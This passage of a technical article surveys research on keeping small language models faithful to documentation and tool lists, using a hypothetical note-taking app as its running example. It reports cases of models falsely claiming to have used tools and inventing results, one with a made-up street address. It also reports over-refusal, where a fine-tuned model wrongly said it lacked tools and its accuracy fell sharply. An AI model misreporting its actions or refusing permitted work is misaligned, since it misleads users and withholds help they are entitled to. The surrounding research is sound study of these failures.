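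On 650 questions from five public tests, the system usually did better than the same model answering from memory. On questions about who held a position at a given time, another model judging the answers preferred the system's 83.7% of the time. Scores for how well the retrieved text supported the system's factual answers ranged from 78.8% to 86.4% across the tests. So a good deal of what this small model wrote lacked full support, even with a separate check of every claim.

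Answering from memory whenever the model is confident would be a mistake for Jotter. A model confident that note-taking apps export to Excel would say so, and the software would never consult the documentation. A support chatbot should have the documentation in its input for every product question, however confident the model is.

Haque and colleagues also report a persistent failure they call "False-Premise Overclaiming". In one of their tests, 39% of the questions assumed something false or unresolved, and the right response was to decline or correct the assumption. The system sometimes answered as if the assumption were true. Customers often ask such questions. Someone who writes "Where do I find the Excel export?" assumes it exists, and the search will return a passage about exporting that seems to fit.

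They suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching for an answer. Jotter could do this with its list of features. The software would identify the feature the customer mentions, look for it in the list, and send the model an explicit message if it isn't there. This message would be similar to the error message that stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from inventing values in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. The check depends on having a complete list and on recognizing that "spreadsheet download" and "Excel export" are the same feature, but a person can read the list and correct it.

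## Training a model to use documentation and tool lists

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to answer from documentation. The company would train Jotter's chatbot to look for the export limit in the page supplied with the question, and to say so if the page doesn't give one, instead of training it to state that the limit is 20 notes. The documentation stays in the input, as in ordinary retrieval, and the training changes only what the model does with it.

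A model trained to rely on documentation needs less retraining when the product changes. When the limit rises to 50, someone edits the page, and the model answers 50 without further training. The company still has to repeat the training when its supplier retires the base model, but it can reuse the same examples, because they don't have to match the current product.

Training pages may work better if they describe invented apps with different limits. If every page gives the limit as 20, the model can lower its penalty by memorising 20 and ignoring the page. If the pages instead give limits of 20, 35, 50 and 80 equally often, a model that ignores the page can do no better than give each number a probability of one quarter, for a penalty of 1.39 every time, whereas using the page can bring the penalty close to zero.

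### Gorilla and documentation that changes

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with programming interfaces in *Gorilla*. They fine-tuned the small model LLaMA 7B to write the line of code that loads a suitable AI model for a request, such as removing the background from a photo. The code had to use one of 1,645 documented calls from three public collections, and GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each call. The researchers trained one version on requests and answers alone, and another with the documentation of the right call added to every request.

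Software counted hallucinations by breaking each line of code into its parts and comparing them with the calls in the database. A call that matched nothing in the database counted as a hallucination, while a real call that didn't suit the request counted as an ordinary error. This method again depends on the closed-world assumption, because it works only if the database is complete.

The table gives the results for one collection, TensorFlow Hub. The remaining answers were real calls that didn't suit the request.

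| Documentation supplied in the test | Trained without documents: correct | Trained without documents: invented | Trained with documents: correct | Trained with documents: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 5.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Found by keyword search | 34.3% | 20.4% | 41.9% | 2.8% |
| Found by an OpenAI search model | 52.4% | 19.7% | 65.0% | 2.3% |
| The right document | 82.9% | 13.3% | 94.2% | 1.9% |

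The version trained with documents was useless without them, which suggests it had learned to use documentation and memorised hardly any calls. The version trained without documents invented more calls when given the right document than when given none.

When the search failed, the version trained with documents rarely invented a call, but it often chose a real one that was wrong for the request. Its training had never included a wrong document, so it was not trained to reject one.

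Patil and colleagues also changed the documentation at test time. In one example, they replaced an image model with a newer version, and in another they moved it to a different repository. The generated code reflected both changes. They give these as illustrations and don't report how often the language model adapted. The other test requests were new, but many probably involved calls that the language model had seen in training.

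### RAFT and irrelevant passages

Some of the same researchers then dealt with wrong documents. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, used training examples that contain a question, the document with the answer and four irrelevant documents, called distractors. The desired answer quotes the relevant sentence and reasons from it. In simplified form, the loss that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for this method is

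loss = −log p(reasoning with quotation, then answer | question, right document, distractors; θ)

Because the quotation is part of the text to predict, the model has to pick out the right sentence to get a low loss.

In some examples the researchers supplied only distractors but kept the desired answer the same, so that the model would memorise some answers. The best share of examples with the right document was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. Examples without it are bad training for a support chatbot, because they reward a confident answer when the supplied text doesn't contain one. Jotter could keep these examples but change the desired answer to "The documentation doesn't say".

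The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the five tests. All rows except the last are for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) | Hugging Face calls | TensorFlow Hub calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, documents supplied | 0.0 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| Trained on questions and answers, no documents | 6.4 | 61.1 | 86.6 |
| Trained on questions and answers, documents supplied in the test | 4.4 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
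| RAFT | 35.3 | 74.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5, documents supplied | 41.5 | 29.1 | 65.6 |

Documents again lowered the scores of a model that had trained without them. RAFT scored far higher than the untrained model, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly because the untrained model answered in the wrong style. On TensorFlow Hub, a model that had memorised answers did as well as RAFT. The quotations and reasoning helped on most tests, and without them the HotpotQA score fell to 25.6%.

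RAFT is also weak evidence that the habit persists after a product change, because the researchers deliberately tested it on the same set of documents they used in training. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a variant that adds 300 passages of general text to 740 technical ones to make the habit less dependent on one subject.

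### Rewards for following the source

More recent work often uses reinforcement learning. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, built 10,000 training questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had GPT-4o write a passage for each. In some passages a false claim replaced the true fact, so a model that answered from memory would be wrong. Varying Jotter's export limit would serve the same purpose.

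The model writes a long answer and then a short one, which earns a point if it matches the expected answer exactly. Long answers are harder to grade automatically, so the researchers replace the original passage with the long answer and award a second point if the model can still reach the right short answer. Correct formatting earns a third point. This training raised Llama 3 8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6%. However, every training question had an answer in its passage, so the model got no practice with questions like the one about Excel. A long answer that added an invented feature to a correct fact could also earn full marks.

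Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward an answer for depending on the evidence:

reward = log p(answer | question, evidence) − log p(answer | question)

If Jotter's export page raises the probability of the answer "PDF" from 0.2 to 0.9, the reward is 1.5. If the model would give that answer a probability of 0.9 without the page, the reward is zero. But the page would also raise the probability of the wrong answer "choose Share, then Export, then Excel", because most of those words appear on it. The researchers also tested the reward combined with a check for correctness, which Jotter would need.

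A company can train the search model instead of the answering model. *FedRAG* (Fajardo, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that measures how probable the right answer becomes with each retrieved passage, then trains the search model to score passages by that measure. This could train Jotter's search to retrieve the page on offline mode for questions about planes, without changing the chatbot's weights. The paper notes that fewer researchers have studied this option.

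### Learning to search and to give up

A model can also learn to run its own searches, several if necessary, before it answers. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary rewards for correct answers make such a model less likely to say "I don't know". The paper compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to search, using a small set of 80 questions that required combining facts. Judging from the reported percentages, correct answers rose from 33 to 41, but "I don't know" answers fell sharply, from 15 to three, and wrong answers rose from 32 to 36.

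Liu and colleagues then tried giving half a point for "I don't know" whenever all of a model's attempts at a question had failed. The model learned to give up on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward. Their solution is to mostly withhold the half point until accuracy stops improving. Even then, they withhold it on questions where the model's attempts still differ widely, because the model may yet find the answer. They report an average gain of 15.8 points on a measure that combines accuracy with appropriate abstention.

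Jotter has an easier task in one respect, because it can check whether the pages in a training example contain the answer and reward the model accordingly. Liu and colleagues have to infer from repeated failure that a question is too hard.

*SAAS* (2026) describes a training method that penalises searches when the model can answer correctly without them. This saves time on stable facts, but it is risky for questions about a product, because an answer that was correct during training may now be wrong.

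### Training for reasoning and invented tools

A chatbot that uses documentation well may still claim to have tools that it lacks. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 296 tools and two requests for each. In one request, the user names a tool that the model doesn't have, such as one for finding a restaurant's address. In the other, the model has only a tool that is unsuitable for the task. The researchers counted a hallucination if the model claimed or tried to use a missing tool, used the unsuitable one, or made up the result. In one reply, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the address tool and invented a street address.

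They then trained this model with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. The last column of the table gives its score on such tasks when the right tools are available.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, unsuitable tool | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool training without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
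| Tool training with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With written reasoning, plus a rule in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With written reasoning, plus preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in hallucinations is most closely tied to reasoning. The model that wrote out its reasoning also learned far more about using tools, so some of the increase may come from a stronger habit of calling them. But hallucinations also rose when they trained the model only on mathematics problems, which supports their explanation. The damage was specific, since the model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points.

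The prompt told the model not to use tools it hadn't explicitly been given. This rule barely helped, whereas in Tang and colleagues' study, a few sentences about the model's limits nearly halved the failures. The model given the rule had just been trained intensively to call tools, and the rule didn't say what to do instead. A company that trains its own model therefore can't count on a prompt to undo the side effects of that training.

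*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same request. When the tool was missing, the preferred answer admitted this and the rejected one invented a result. When the tool was available, the preferred answer used it and the rejected one refused. For each answer pair, let

gap = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

The method, called direct preference optimisation, then lowers

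loss = −log σ(β × (gap in the model being trained − gap in the original model))

Here β sets how strongly the training pushes the two answers apart. Hallucinations fell considerably but stayed well above their level before any tool training, and the model lost almost half of its gains in tool use.

### Training a model to decline

Declining need not have such large drawbacks. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) trained models to choose between calling a tool, asking for a missing detail and saying they couldn't help. Their impossible requests resembled the possible ones, so a model with access to student records might have to recognise that these don't include grades.

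The table compares models that had only ordinary tool training with models that also learned from these examples. The first measure is how often a model called a tool when it had none. The second is how often it made the right call on a separate test where a suitable tool was available.

| Model and training | Called a nonexistent tool | Made the right call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, ordinary | 16% | 57.9% |
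| 4 billion weights, supervised examples added | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| 4 billion weights, preference training added | 1.9% | 54.0% |
| 8 billion weights, ordinary | 19% | 62.2% |
| 8 billion weights, supervised examples added | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| 8 billion weights, preference training added | 1.2% | 62.5% |

The larger model stopped inventing tools almost entirely and remained just as good at using real ones. Supervised training made both models too cautious. Ross and colleagues think preference training worked better because it used wrong answers alongside right ones and a balanced mix of examples.

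Carelessly chosen refusals in the training data can seriously damage a model. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of their own examples and public ones. On 400 simple programming requests, the trained model answered 374 without calling a tool, and in 255 of those it said it had no access to the tool it had just received. Its accuracy on a wider set of requests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The researchers blame the stock refusals in about 1,750 of the roughly 21,000 training examples, as well as other examples that began without a tool call.

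Removing the refusals and reducing the other examples restored accuracy to 84.8%, but the model then declined only 75.0% of the requests that no available tool could handle, down from 88.8% before any training. Adding examples in which the necessary tool was missing did not change this rate, because the test always included a tool that looked relevant. Adding examples with a tool on the right subject but with the wrong function raised the rate to 89.6%.

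Although the model had become better at deciding whether a tool suited a request, it had also become worse at pausing before it used one. In an unfamiliar online shop, it was supposed to ask before paying, cancelling or refunding. Over 547 tasks it failed to ask 64 times, compared with 24 times when trained without the added examples and 7 times before any training.

### Three training items for Jotter

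These results suggest that each of Jotter's own training items needs the text the chatbot would see, a question, a preferred answer and, for preference training, a tempting wrong answer.

| | Present feature | Absent feature | Unavailable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages supplied | PDF export, storage limits, notebook sharing | PDF export, the Share menu, importing notes | PDF export, sharing notes by email |
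| Tools listed | None | None | None |
| Question | "Can I save a note as a PDF?" | "Can I export my notes to Excel?" | "Could you email me these instructions?" |
| Preferred answer | "Yes. The export page says 'Jotter exports notes to PDF.' Open the note, choose Share, then Export." | "The pages I have mention only PDF export, so I can't confirm an Excel export." | "I can't send email from this chat, but you can copy the steps from here." |
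| Rejected answer | "I have no information about PDF export." | "Yes. Choose Share, then Export, then Excel." | "I've just emailed you the steps." |

Each item also needs a counterpart with the opposite answer. In one, the export page lists Excel, and the preferred answer is yes. In another, the tool list includes email, and the preferred response is a request to send the message. Without these counterparts, the model could learn to say no to every question about Excel or email, whatever its input contained.

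The items should also cover many invented apps with different features and tools, to keep the model from memorising Jotter's. The company should hold back some of these apps for testing. If the model handles an app it has never seen, it will probably also handle the next version of Jotter.

### Whether strong models need this training

A strong current model may already do all this. Even in 2023, GPT-3.5, when given the right document, chose the right TensorFlow Hub call 95.0% of the time and invented one only 0.3% of the time, slightly better than Gorilla on both measures. Kovalenko and Redchych's best training for declining unsuitable requests only returned their small model to its original level. In Tang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol never falsely claimed to have taken an action.

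A 2025 study by Si and colleagues was less reassuring. It compared how well models answered from true passages and from similar passages with a false fact inserted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 72.2% to 36.0% and OpenAI's o1 dropped from 89.7% to 57.9%, while DeepSeek R1 lost only about six points. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 58.2% on the false passages without any special training, so a stronger model isn't necessarily more faithful to its sources.

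However, these passages contradicted what the models had learned, and a model may be right to discount a text that does so. Such conflicts are also rarer for Jotter than for a famous product.

Tool lists are a problem for large models too. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, hallucinated in 1.0% of Yin and colleagues' tests without tools, but in 15.5% of those with an unsuitable tool. The version trained for reasoning hallucinated more often, at 4.4% and 21.3%. Sethi and colleagues also cite research in which larger models and models trained for reasoning still did not abstain reliably.

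None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on a product's documentation. Jotter can run that test in an afternoon by giving a current model the manual and a clear prompt, then asking it about features the product has, features it lacks, and unavailable actions. If the model answers well, this training would add little.

This training is most useful to a company that must run a small model on its own hardware, for example to keep customers' data private. But it can also make small models call tools too rarely. After Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B with examples of missing tools, its average number of tool calls per task in the online shop fell from 6.20 to 0.01.
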